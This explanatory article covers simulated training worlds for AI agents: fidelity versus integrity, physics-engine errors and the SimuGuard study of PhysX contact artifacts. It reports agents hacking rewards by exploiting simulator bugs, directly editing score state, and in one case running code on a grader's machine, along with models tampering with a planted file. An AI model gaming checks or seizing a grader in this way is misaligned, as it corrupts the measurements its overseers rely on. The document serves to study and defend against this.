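# How simulated worlds are kept accurate and protected from the agents inside them

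## What a simulated world is and where the agent's access should end

A simulated world is a program that imitates a setting, such as a warehouse, a video game or a company's computer network, closely enough for an AI agent to act in it. Researchers usually call it an environment. Developers train agents in simulated worlds because mistakes there do no real damage. A simulated robot, for example, can fall over a million times without breaking anything. Developers also test agents there because every agent can start from the same position and attempt the same task.

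Developers who trust a result from a simulated world assume that the agent changed the world only through actions its designers permitted, and that those actions had about the same effects as they would in the setting being imitated. Both assumptions fail in practice, for different reasons, and require largely different fixes.

### The parts of a world

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In a simulated warehouse, for example, the agent might be a robot that pushes crates into a loading bay behind a locked door. The *world state* is all the data describing the warehouse at one moment. The *transition rule* is the program that computes the next world state from the current one and the agent's action. The agent seldom sees the whole state. It receives an *observation*,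 and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software library for such worlds, gives the usual notation. It uses the sign "~", meaning "drawn at random from", because the same push can have different results.

| Part | Notation | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| World state | s | Positions of robot and crates; door locked or open; a clock; a count of deliveries |
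| Action | a | Push north, south, east or west; use the key |
| Transition rule | s′ ~ T(s, a) | Moves the crate, checks for walls, advances the clock, adds one to the count when a crate enters the bay |
| Observation | o ~ O(s′) | The picture from the robot's camera |
| Reward | r = R(s, a, s′) | 1 if the count rose on this step, otherwise 0 |
| Starting state | s ~ μ | Crates scattered at random, door locked, clock and count at zero |

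The transition rule T takes only the present state and the action, so the state has to include anything about the past that matters for the future. That is why it contains the count of deliveries along with the crates. This makes the state a tempting target for tampering, because T treats a count of 40 the same way whether it came from forty deliveries or somebody typed it in.

### One pass of the loop

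The standard way of running such a world goes back to Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, which put a large collection of worlds behind the same two commands, `reset` and `step`. Stripped down, the loop looks like this:

```
observation = world.reset()
finished = False
while not finished:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, finished = world.step(action)
```

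In the warehouse, `reset` scatters the crates, locks the door, sets the clock and the count to zero, and returns the first camera picture. Some steps later, the robot has opened the door and stands just west of a crate, with the bay on the crate's other side. The clock is at 17 and the count is still 0. Given the current picture, the policy chooses "push east", and `step` passes that action to the transition rule. No wall is in the way, so the rule moves the crate into the bay, advances the clock to 18 and raises the count to 1. `step` then returns a new picture, a reward of 1, and a flag for whether the run is over. One run from `reset` to the end is an *episode*.

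The loop has changed little in ten years. OpenEnv, an open framework governed by a committee that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face, keeps the same commands for language-model agents that write code, browse the web or play games. But Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, split the "finished" flag in two. An episode *terminates* when it reaches an end state, such as every crate being in the bay, and is *truncated* when time runs out.

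The *harness* is the program that runs the agent, passes its actions on and brings observations back. The *grader* is the code, model or person that turns the result of an episode into a score. In the warehouse, the grader could just read the final count. In command-line tasks, it is often a set of tests. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, each with a written instruction, a container (an isolated set of files and processes) for the agent to work in, a test suite that checks whether the job is done, and a reference solution.

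According to Towers and colleagues, `step` is "the only mechanism of moving the simulation forward". This is a rule that the library's users have to follow. A Gym-style world is ordinarily a Python object, so any other code in the same program can set its count to 40 without calling `step`.

### Kinds of world

The same loop applies to worlds that work very differently. In a physics simulation, an engine computes how bodies move and collide, and most of the state is positions and velocities. MuJoCo is a common engine and runs eleven of the robot-control worlds in Gymnasium. In a game, the transition rule is the game's own code. The Atari worlds, for instance, run the original games on an emulator of the Atari 2600 console.

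A mock computer system imitates the software that an office worker or programmer would use. OpenEnv's *Agent World Model* documents 1,000 of these systems, each with its own tools, database and checking code, and 10,000 tasks in total. The world state in such a system is the rows in its tables and the files on its disk.

The remaining kind is the learned model, a neural network that developers train on recordings to predict what happens next. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined one for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network reads the last 32 states and motor commands and predicts the 45 numbers that describe the robot's body a fiftieth of a second later. Nobody wrote laws of motion into it, so there is no line of code to correct when a prediction is wrong.

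### Three ways the warehouse can fail

If the delivery count reaches 40 in an episode where an honest robot could have made 10 deliveries, at least three different things might have happened.

The robot may have pushed crates hard against the locked door at an angle the programmers never tried. When a crate and the door overlap for one step, the collision code moves the crate out on the wrong side, and the count goes up. Every action was permitted and the transition rule ran each time, but it produced the wrong result. This is *simulator exploitation*, and agents in physics engines have found many such errors.

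The agent may instead have changed the count without moving a crate, by finding the file where the simulator stores it and changing a 3 to a 40. This is a *direct write*, a change to world state that skips the transition rule, and it works however good the collision code is. The agent could have unlocked the door or turned back the clock just as easily in the same way.

In the worst case, the agent takes over the simulator. Suppose the warehouse lets the agent attach a text label to each crate, and a flaw makes the simulator run part of certain labels as code. The agent has sent only a permitted kind of input, but its code now runs with all the simulator's powers. It can edit the count, replace the transition rule or falsify the log. OpenEnv's *Concepts* places the reward code inside the environment, as Gym did, so an agent that controls the simulator in that arrangement also controls the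 reward. Something close to this happened in an early version of a task from *Incident-Arena* (2026), a reliability benchmark for agents, when an agent used a flaw in the environment to gain the ability to run code on the grader's machine.

Researchers often call all of these *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by any means other than doing the intended task. The term is convenient, but it hides the fact that these problems need different fixes, such as correcting the collision code or restricting write access to files. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, makes a similar point about measurement, arguing that reward hacking covers distinct mechanisms that "should not be pooled into one rate".

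### A bad reward in a sound world

An agent can also hack a reward when nothing in the world is broken. In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track progress towards the finish line. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire repeatedly, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

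The boat moved as the game's code specified, the targets reappeared on schedule, and the agent raised its score only by hitting targets. The warehouse equivalent would be a robot that repeatedly pushes one crate into the bay and drags it out, earning a point each time the crate goes in. The solution had to be a change to what earned points, or at least to the layout that rewarded circling, because neither tighter sealing of the world nor better physics would have helped.

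*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, sorts reward hacking into flawed rewards and weak environments, but calls the border between them fuzzy. In one case, researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards rose because the agents had learned to run out of the zone in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary logic, so the paper classes the case as a weak environment. If they had penalised the agents for leaving the zone, it would have counted as a flawed reward.

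*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) goes further and counts the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so a simulator bug becomes another way of specifying a task wrongly. That is reasonable for judging whether the designer got what they wanted. For repairing the system, it is more useful to ask whether the transition rule ran and whether its result was right before asking whether the reward was sensible.

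### Fidelity and integrity

*Fidelity* is how closely the simulated world's responses match those of the setting it imitates. Integrity concerns who can change what. The agent may send actions and receive observations across the *integrity boundary*, but nothing else may cross it.

A simulated world can be accurate or protected from its agent without being both. Suppose the warehouse runs on a remote server that accepts four push commands and a key, and the server has no security flaws. The crate will still go through the locked door if the collision code is wrong. The Atari emulator has the opposite problem. Towers and colleagues credit it with full fidelity because it runs the original games, but the score is a few bytes of the emulator's memory, and a program with permission to write there can set it to anything.

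Fidelity and integrity also call for different kinds of evidence. Fidelity comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. The warehouse can have badly wrong air resistance and still train a good crate-pusher, because no crate moves fast enough for it to matter. Errors matter if they change which behaviour looks best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) accordingly defines a model of a world as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another while the true transitions rank them the other way round. That definition doesn't depend on who has access to the model's memory. A small gap matters much more for integrity, because one writable path to the count is enough for an agent to change it, even if a thousand others are closed.

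### What an agent needs before it can write directly

Whether an agent can make a direct write depends heavily on the form of its actions. Singh describes a walking policy for ANYmal D that sends out twelve numbers fifty times a second, one target position for each joint. The simulator treats these numbers only as joint positions, so no combination of them can open a file. The policy can still find a gait that works only because the simulated physics is wrong, and may get very good at this over years of training, but it cannot reach the record of its own score.

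An agent with a command line can name a file and overwrite it in one short command. According to *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on real terminal work, early frameworks for terminal agents wrapped shell commands in a fixed set of structured tools, while later ones let the agent run any command and read the results.

The wider action set alone can make the difference, even when the task stays the same. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, started from ordinary text games such as Wordle, where a player can do little except guess a word. In their notation the game has a set of actions A_E, and they add a second set A_W of file tools, so that the agent now chooses from A_E ∪ A_W. The reward function carries over unchanged. They then planted openings on purpose, among them a hidden file with the answer. A player who can only guess words cannot reach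 that file, while a player with a command for printing files can. (Reading the answer changes nothing in the world, but it still crosses the integrity boundary, since the file was never part of the observation.)

Agents don't always use a route that is open to them. In the two-player games, Roth and colleagues planted a file whose contents went straight into the opponent's observations. Seven of the twelve models never wrote to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4% of its runs, each three games long.

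A direct write therefore requires an action that can name what the agent wants to change, a program that will carry out the command with permission to write, and a live copy of the state that the program can reach. If any of these is missing, the edit fails. A command line inside the warehouse can't be used to edit the count if the count is stored on another machine that accepts only pushes. The takeover is harder to rule out this way because it needs only an input that the simulator mishandles, though twelve numbers of fixed size allow far fewer such inputs than free text does.

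An agent in a simulator can affect the specification of its task if the simulator is a mock computer system with the tests on the same disk as the agent's work. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that an agent in a sandboxed simulator has no means of doing this, and that such tampering was a worry for agents in the real world. That was mostly right for policies that move joints or press game buttons.

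OpenEnv's documentation describes one current way to limit the agent's access. The training software calls `reset`, `step` and `state`, while the agent gets only tools. It calls these through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for programs to offer functions to language models, and in training each tool call passes through `step`. OpenEnv reserves the names `reset`, `step`, `state` and `close`, and raises an error if a developer tries to give the agent a tool with one of those names. Even `reset` is worth withholding, because an agent that could call it might abandon every episode that was going badly. Most of OpenEnv's worlds do not use this tool interface yet, and reserving names limits only what the agent can call. OpenEnv's own coding world takes a string of Python as its action, and if that Python runs where it can reach the server's memory or files, the agent can get at the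 state without calling a reserved function.

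## How agents exploit errors in physics engines

If a physics engine miscalculates the result of an unusual movement in a way that helps the agent, training will favour that movement over one that a real body could make, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the movement is physically possible. Over millions of attempts, the agent is likely to come across even a rare error.

### One physics step

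A physics engine advances the world in short steps, usually a few milliseconds long. In each step it does four jobs, though engines differ in the order:

1. It adds up the forces on every body, such as gravity, friction and the pull of motors.
2. It *integrates*, which means using those forces to compute each body's velocity and position at the end of the step.
3. It detects contacts, by looking for bodies that touch or overlap.
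4. It resolves overlaps, by pushing the bodies apart.

Real bodies move and collide continuously, and they conserve energy as they do. A physics engine approximates each part of this process separately, and an error in any part can make a body speed up without a physical cause.

### Errors in the forces

Some of the forces come from the world's builders, who decide what each action does. OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with boxes and ramps, rewarding the hiders when no seeker could see them and the seekers otherwise. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes six successive phases of the agents' strategy, including one in which they built shelters from boxes. Some of their tricks relied on errors in the simulated physics. The technology site Packt Hub lists one called box surfing, in which a seeker on top of a box grabbed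 it and rode it to the hiders.

That worked because the agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, even when they had nothing to push against. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across the floor by its edges, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as their hands pull it. In the simulation, the force that moved the agent produced no equal and opposite force on the crate. The engine may have correctly computed the motion from a force that should not have existed.

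Simulated motors can also be too powerful. HalfCheetah is a standard test world in which a flat, two-legged runner with six motors earns reward mainly for forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used automatic search to tune the settings of a learning algorithm on HalfCheetah. They expected the cheetah to learn to walk and then run, but some agents learned to cartwheel instead and kept gaining speed. In one search, the top five agents averaged a total reward of about 50,000 over 1,000 steps. The reward per step is roughly the speed in metres per second, so they averaged about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres an hour. In some runs the cheetah moved so fast that the numbers overflowed and the simulator stopped with an error.

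Zhang and colleagues attribute the crash to a bug that lets the forward speed grow without limit. The motor model probably contributes. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements that uses the same world, describes each action as six numbers between −1 and 1, which the simulator scales directly into torques. Real motors lose torque as they spin faster, but these simulated motors can give full torque at any speed. Their power therefore has no upper limit, which a cheetah rolling like a wheel can readily exploit.

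Whether the agents found the cartwheel depended on the search method. One method returned to an earlier checkpoint whenever performance dropped sharply. A cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and this method kept undoing the falls, so its agents learned a fast, ordinary run and mostly scored around 10,000. A training run that reveals no flaws is therefore weak evidence that an engine is sound, because another training method might expose one in the same engine.

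Overflow can also produce a perfect score rather than a crash. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by copying them, adding random changes and keeping the best. One contributor, Robert Feldt, tried in 1997 to evolve a controller for the cable that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The controller was supposed to stop the aircraft quickly without straining it, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the computed force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, as an odometer does. The scoring code counted zero force as a perfectly gentle landing, so it gave high scores to controllers that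 would have been among the worst possible on a real carrier.

Fixing such errors one at a time can be slow. In another account, William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of the forces between atoms that the physicists had checked carefully. The search put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, the search produced an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Their model was presumably accurate for the arrangements chemists normally consider, but nothing limited the search to those.

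### Errors in integration

The simplest way to integrate is the explicit Euler method. It holds velocity and force constant from the start of a step until its end. For a spring without friction, this adds energy at every step.

Let x be the distance of a weight from its resting point, v its velocity, h the length of the step, and ω the rate at which the spring naturally swings, in radians per second. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, so the method computes

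x′ = x + hv  
v′ = v − hω²x

The energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), which a real frictionless spring would keep constant. Putting x′ and v′ into that formula gives

E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]

The two terms containing the product xv cancel, and what remains is

E′ = (1 + ω²h²)E

So the energy grows by the same factor at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. With ω = 10, about one and a half swings a second, and steps of 4 milliseconds, the factor is 1.0016. Over the 250 steps in a second, the energy grows by a factor of 1.0016²⁵⁰, a gain of about 49 percent. After ten seconds the spring has over fifty times its original energy.

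A faster swing makes this far worse because ω is squared. At 50 radians per second, or about eight swings a second, the energy grows by a factor of about 18,000 every second, by the same calculation.

Karl Sims ran into this kind of error in the work he published in 1994. He was evolving creatures made of jointed blocks, and selecting those that swam fastest. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which, as Lehman and colleagues relate, was good enough for typical motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A limb in water isn't a frictionless spring, so the formula doesn't give their actual gain, but it does explain why fast twitching paid better than slow paddling. (Other creatures of his scored well on land by growing tall and falling over. That was correct physics and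 a badly chosen reward.)

Changing the order of the calculation removes most of the problem. The *semi-implicit* Euler method computes the new velocity first and then uses it to find the new position, so that x′ = x + hv′. For the same spring, it keeps the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv exactly constant. The true energy varies slightly within each swing but doesn't build up. The method takes no more computation. HalfCheetah runs this way in *FlowOpt Policy*, with two steps of 25 milliseconds for each action. But the motion grows without bound once hω passes 2, which for steps of that length happens above 80 radians per second. Lengthening the step to save computing time lowers this limit, bringing it closer to movements that the agent can make.

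### Errors in contact

Physics engines usually check for contact only once per time step. A crate moving at 5 metres per second travels 2 centimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can pass through a thin door between checks. If a check finds the crate partly inside the door, the engine has to push it out, which can give the crate speed that didn't come from the robot.

Suppose the engine finds an overlap of 21.5 millimetres, about the width of a thumb, and removes all of it in one 4-millisecond step. The object has to move at 0.0215 / 0.004 ≈ 5.4 metres per second. If it is moving upwards and still has that speed after the step, it will rise v²/2g, or about 1.5 metres.

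Some simulated creatures have evolved to move by exploiting physics errors. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots, built from small cells, in a simulator that set its own time step. To save time, it used longer steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that smaller creatures are more stable. Evolution then produced creatures with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the contact, and the force that pushed the cells back out made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Nick Cheney's team fixed the problem by adding damping at the ground, raising the minimum size and changing how the simulator set its time step.

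Sims had a similar problem with jumping. His creatures learned to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, evolved robots learned to wiggle straight up walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's engine. The hide-and-seek agents found contact errors as well. According to Packt Hub, hiders used these errors to get ramps out of the play area so that seekers couldn't use them, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

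### Soft contacts, hard contacts and engines without overlaps

The speed an overlap produces depends on how the engine removes it. MuJoCo, the engine behind HalfCheetah, treats contact as soft and pushes overlapping bodies apart gradually, with a default time constant of 20 milliseconds, but bodies pressed hard together sink slightly into each other. PhysX, Nvidia's engine, treats contact as hard and separates the bodies within the step, up to a maximum speed that the developer can set. Nvidia warns in the documentation that bodies created overlapping may fly apart violently, and recommends lowering that maximum.

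In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with a can and a basket from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They placed the can at rest in 300 positions in and around the basket and ran each engine for half a second without a robot. In nearly all the positions, the can and basket overlapped by at least 5 millimetres. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and ended up at least 4 centimetres away.

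| Engine and setting | Can thrown (%) | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, with RoboTwin's settings | 91 | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90 | 6.86 | 73 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90 | 16.78 | 200 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65 | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
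| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42 | 1.99 | 3.8 |

Using more solver iterations, the passes the engine makes to work out contact forces, nearly doubled the exit speed, even though more iterations normally count as more careful physics. This was probably because the engine removed the whole overlap at once more thoroughly. With RoboTwin's settings, the typical exit speed was 0.13 metres per second for overlaps under 10 millimetres and 9.4 metres per second for deeper ones, so a designer who tested only light touches would have missed the problem.

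The MuJoCo rows show that the degree of softness matters, since shortening the time constant to 8 milliseconds brought back much of the throwing. Soft contact also doesn't prevent exploitation entirely, because the hide-and-seek agents exploited the physics in MuJoCo.

A more thorough approach is to prevent overlaps. Rigid IPC, an engine that Ferguson and colleagues published in 2021, guarantees that no step ends with two bodies intersecting. It gives nearby surfaces a repulsive energy that grows without limit as the gap between them shrinks to zero. It also checks the whole path of each movement, not just the end, and shortens any movement that would cross a surface. Because the engine never has to remove an overlap, it never produces the burst of speed that removing one can cause. The extra checks take more computing.

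Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes from Rigid IPC's test collection in Rigid IPC, MuJoCo and PhysX. None of the scenes has a robot, so no body should move much faster than it would in free fall. Rigid IPC and MuJoCo passed every scene. PhysX failed one, in which a heavy cube lands on a light one. The cubes overlapped by up to 32 millimetres, and the light cube left at 63 metres per second, 4.7 times the free-fall speed. The scenes are small and come from a collection built for one of the engines, so the results don't rank the engines in general. Rigid IPC's guarantee also covers only intersections, so the engine would still simulate a motor of unlimited power or a floor with the wrong friction.

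### When the engine fails a correct policy

In all the historical cases, the agent gained from the error. Researchers tend to notice such errors because a cartwheeling cheetah or a flying creature is hard to miss. When an error makes a good policy fail, the result looks like an ordinary failure, and the benchmark scores it as one.

In one RoboTwin episode, a robot sets a 10-gram can in a basket and lets go. In a single physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot isn't touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. The camera records too few frames to capture the jump in speed, so somebody watching the video sees the can fly off without any visible cause.

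Zhou and colleagues built a tool called SimuGuard to find such events, which they call *contact artifacts*. It records the state of every body at every physics step and then applies three tests:

- **A sudden start at a contact.** The object touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. It must then travel at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds, and either fly free or keep hitting its container violently.
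- **Too fast for gravity.** The object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the speed it would have reached by falling through the height Δz that it dropped.
- **Too fast for the robot.** If the robot was pushing something that carried the object along, such as a basket with bread in it, the object must have moved at least 1.5 times as fast as its carrier.

The second test matters most where robots drop things on purpose. When the task was to throw bottles into a bin, it removed all 20 events that the first test had picked out. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 40 of the clips that SimuGuard selected, mixed with 20 clips of fast but legitimate motion. They found 37 of the 40 selected clips physically implausible, and none of the 20 legitimate ones.

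Finding an artifact doesn't prove that it changed the result. For that, SimuGuard reruns the episode with the same robot commands and one physical setting changed. The comparison works only if the rerun would otherwise be identical, which turned out to be fiddly. PhysX keeps hidden data about ongoing contacts and cannot restore it from a saved state, so each replay has to start from the first step. Some benchmarks alter the state between steps, and RoboTwin's success check reads the gripper opening that the robot last requested, which isn't part of the physics at all. With all of this recorded, 96 out of 96 failed episodes replayed exactly, down to the last bit, over 2.4 million steps. (Replay has wider uses as a check on agents.)

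### How common the artifacts were

The researchers first audited LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions, on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. Artifacts clustered in five tasks that require putting an object into a thin-walled container. On those tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. A second model, HyVLA, failed ten times on the five container tasks, and six of those failures contained an artifact.

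Physics artifacts appeared in 40 of the 44 failures, but this doesn't show that the engine caused all 40. When the researchers replayed them with the object's separation speed limited to 1 metre per second for a fraction of a second around the artifact, 21 became successes. Later artifacts may have caused some of the remaining 19 failures. When the limit applied to every object until the end of the episode, 32 of the 40 succeeded.

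Artifacts also appeared in 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes, mostly on the can task, where a can that shoots out of the basket sometimes lands back in it. Ten of the 19 became failures when the researchers slowed the ejection. Nobody had trained LingBot-VA to exploit this bug, and these successes look like luck. But a training run that rewarded passing the same success check would reinforce whatever actions came before the lucky bounce, much as evolution did with Sims's jumping creatures.

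The error also affected which layouts of objects were used for testing. Before testing a policy on a layout, RoboTwin runs a scripted demonstration that uses the exact position of every object, and it skips the layout if the demonstration fails. It skipped 22 layouts on the can task. Sixteen of the failed demonstrations contained an artifact, and 13 of those 16 succeeded once the researchers limited the separation speed.

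### The faulty threshold

The recordings show that in most of the can episodes, PhysX was removing an overlap that did not exist, so the robot had not pressed the can into the basket wall. At the moment of ejection, PhysX typically reported an overlap of 21.5 millimetres, while the two pieces involved were typically 15 millimetres apart. The can had moved less than a millimetre in that step.

PhysX measures the distance between two convex pieces with a standard method called GJK. The method combines the two pieces into a single shape, arranged so that the distance between them equals the distance from that shape to the origin. It then closes in on the nearest point by trying small triangles of corner points, replacing one corner at a time. A triangle that is almost a straight line would cause rounding errors, so PhysX discards any triangle with corners a, b and c for which

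|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.00000012

The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, with lengths in metres, so the test checks the triangle's size rather than its shape. A well-shaped right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres fails it, and the thin wall of a basket is made of pieces about that small.

After the search discards a good triangle, it can stop early and return points that are not the closest. The next routine uses those points to choose a face of one of the pieces, and the face it chooses points away from the other piece. PhysX measures from that face, so it treats the gap between the pieces plus the thickness of one of them as a deep overlap. It then removes this false overlap in a single step, as it would a real one.

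Nvidia had already lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶ in PhysX 5.4.0, but the simulator that RoboTwin runs on still bundled version 5.3.1. Zhou and colleagues first tested both thresholds by feeding the recorded positions to the collision code outside the simulator. The old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. The new one produced none of them and kept four real contacts at their correct depth. They then changed only the threshold inside the simulator and ran the scripted demonstration on 60 layouts of each of two tasks. The number of runs with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a bowl-stacking task.

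This is unusually strong evidence for one cause, but that cause does not explain every artifact. The cube that left at 63 metres per second had actually overlapped its neighbour, and the new threshold did not affect it.

### Scores after the repair

Until somebody repairs an engine, the people running a benchmark have to decide what to do with the affected episodes. Their choice made a large difference on the five container tasks.

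| How the researchers scored the five tasks | LingBot-VA (%) | HyVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As reported by the benchmark | 83.1 | 90.0 |
| Affected episodes replayed with a brief speed limit | 87.3 | 91.0 |
| Affected episodes left out | 98.0 | 95.6 |
| New runs with the speed limit always on | 87.1 | 78.4 |
| New runs with the repaired threshold | 98 | 94 |

HyVLA leads in the first row and trails in the third. Leaving episodes out is simple, but it assumes they were no harder than the rest. Keeping the speed limit on throughout is the remedy in PhysX's documentation, but it changed the tasks themselves. LingBot-VA's success at putting objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 percent.

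Repairing the threshold avoids these choices. In a matched set of 100 new episodes per engine, LingBot-VA succeeded 89 times with the old threshold and 98 times with the new one, and the artifacts disappeared. On 39 other tasks, it went from 721 to 719 successes out of 780, so the repair didn't make everything easier. HyVLA went from 269 to 290 successes over 300 episodes. With the new threshold, the gap between the two models is too small to mean much.

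Other benchmarks showed smaller effects. The researchers found artifacts in 2 of 400 episodes on LIBERO and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa, all of them slow. Both benchmarks use MuJoCo. LIBERO also has a different mistake in 650 of its 2,000 stored starting positions, where objects sit up to 37.7 millimetres inside the floor or the table. MuJoCo pushes them out and they settle before the robot begins, so the scores barely changed. On RoboLab, which uses PhysX, some objects stuck to the robot's gripper after it had opened.

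SimuGuard was less reliable outside the can task. On RoboLab and on RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, fewer than a third of the events it flagged were real, so a person still has to check them. RoboDojo's false contacts also occur in the version of PhysX that runs on graphics chips, where the faulty threshold has no effect. The researchers have not found what causes them there.

### Comparison with a real robot

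A repaired engine should also be better at predicting which policies work on a real robot. Zhou and colleagues trained five models further on real demonstrations and gave each 30 attempts across three tasks on a two-armed robot. HyVLA ranked first of the five in RoboTwin as released, but fourth on the robot. With the repaired threshold, the simulated ranking matched the real one except for a tie at the top, and the rank correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.97.

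That improvement is less certain than it looks. Only four successes out of 30 separated the top four models on the robot. HyVLA's simulated rank is also based on only its first 100 episodes in the repaired engine. Its success rate over all 300 is 96.7 percent, which would put it above the model that beat it on the robot, so the simulated and robot rankings would no longer match. HyVLA would still lose the first place it held before the repair, so the repair probably did help, but by less than the two correlations suggest.

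On RoboDojo, the researchers compared eight models' results in simulation with published results from real robots. Removing the episodes affected by contact artifacts did not change the models' ranking, so the rank correlation with real success stayed at 0.81. X-VLA succeeded in about 16 percent of simulated episodes and about 3 percent of real ones, and contact artifacts explain almost none of that difference.

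## How close a simulation must be to the real world

Even after developers fix an engine's bugs, the simulation still differs from the real world. Its floor may be slightly too slippery, or its motors may respond a few milliseconds too soon. Every simulator has such errors, so developers need to know how large an error they can accept. That depends largely on how many steps the agent takes and how strongly training optimizes the agent's score.

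### How errors add up over an episode

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for every step that a conveyor keeps running. The conveyor never jams in the simulator, but in the real warehouse it has a 1 percent chance of jamming on each step. After a jam, the robot earns nothing more.

Researchers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a little below 1. The expected total of these weighted rewards is the policy's *value*. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the value of the robot's policy is 100 in the simulator. In the real warehouse it is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25, so a simulator that is 99 percent accurate at each step still overestimates the value by a factor of about two.

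The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how far apart the two values can be for any policy. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the *model error* δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. For the conveyor, δ is 0.01. If the simulator gets the rewards right, then

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

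The lemma squares the horizon because an error on one step can affect every later step. For the conveyor, the limit is 99 and the largest possible value is 100. With γ at 0.999, the limit is 9,990, but no policy could earn more than 1,000, so the lemma no longer rules out any error.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the way earlier proofs added up errors. Those proofs let the simulator misplace another 1 percent of the probability on every step, so the total passes 100 percent after 100 steps and keeps growing. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the share of probability on which the simulator and the real world still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. With correct rewards, this gives

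|V_real − V_sim| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For the conveyor, the new limit is 49.75, which is exactly the gap between 100 and 50.25. Lobel and Parr used a two-state world like this one to prove that no smaller limit holds in general.

Both formulas limit how much one policy's performance can differ between the simulator and the real world. If a developer chooses the policy that performs best in the simulator, its real-world performance can fall short of the best real-world policy's by up to twice that limit. This is because the simulator may score the best real-world policy too low and the chosen policy too high, each by the full limit.

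### Why the winning policy looks better than it is

Training selects the policy with the highest simulated score. A policy can score high because it is good or because errors in the simulator raise its score, so the selected policy is more likely than others to have benefited from an error.

Suppose two policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's score for each is off by +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Each score is right on average. But in three of the four equally likely cases, at least one error is +1, so the top score is 1 too high. In the fourth case both errors are −1, so the top score is 1 too low. On average, the top score is too high by (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. With ten such policies, it is too high by 0.998 on average, because all ten errors are −1 in only one case out of 1,024. A training run compares far more than ten policies, though their errors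 are seldom independent.

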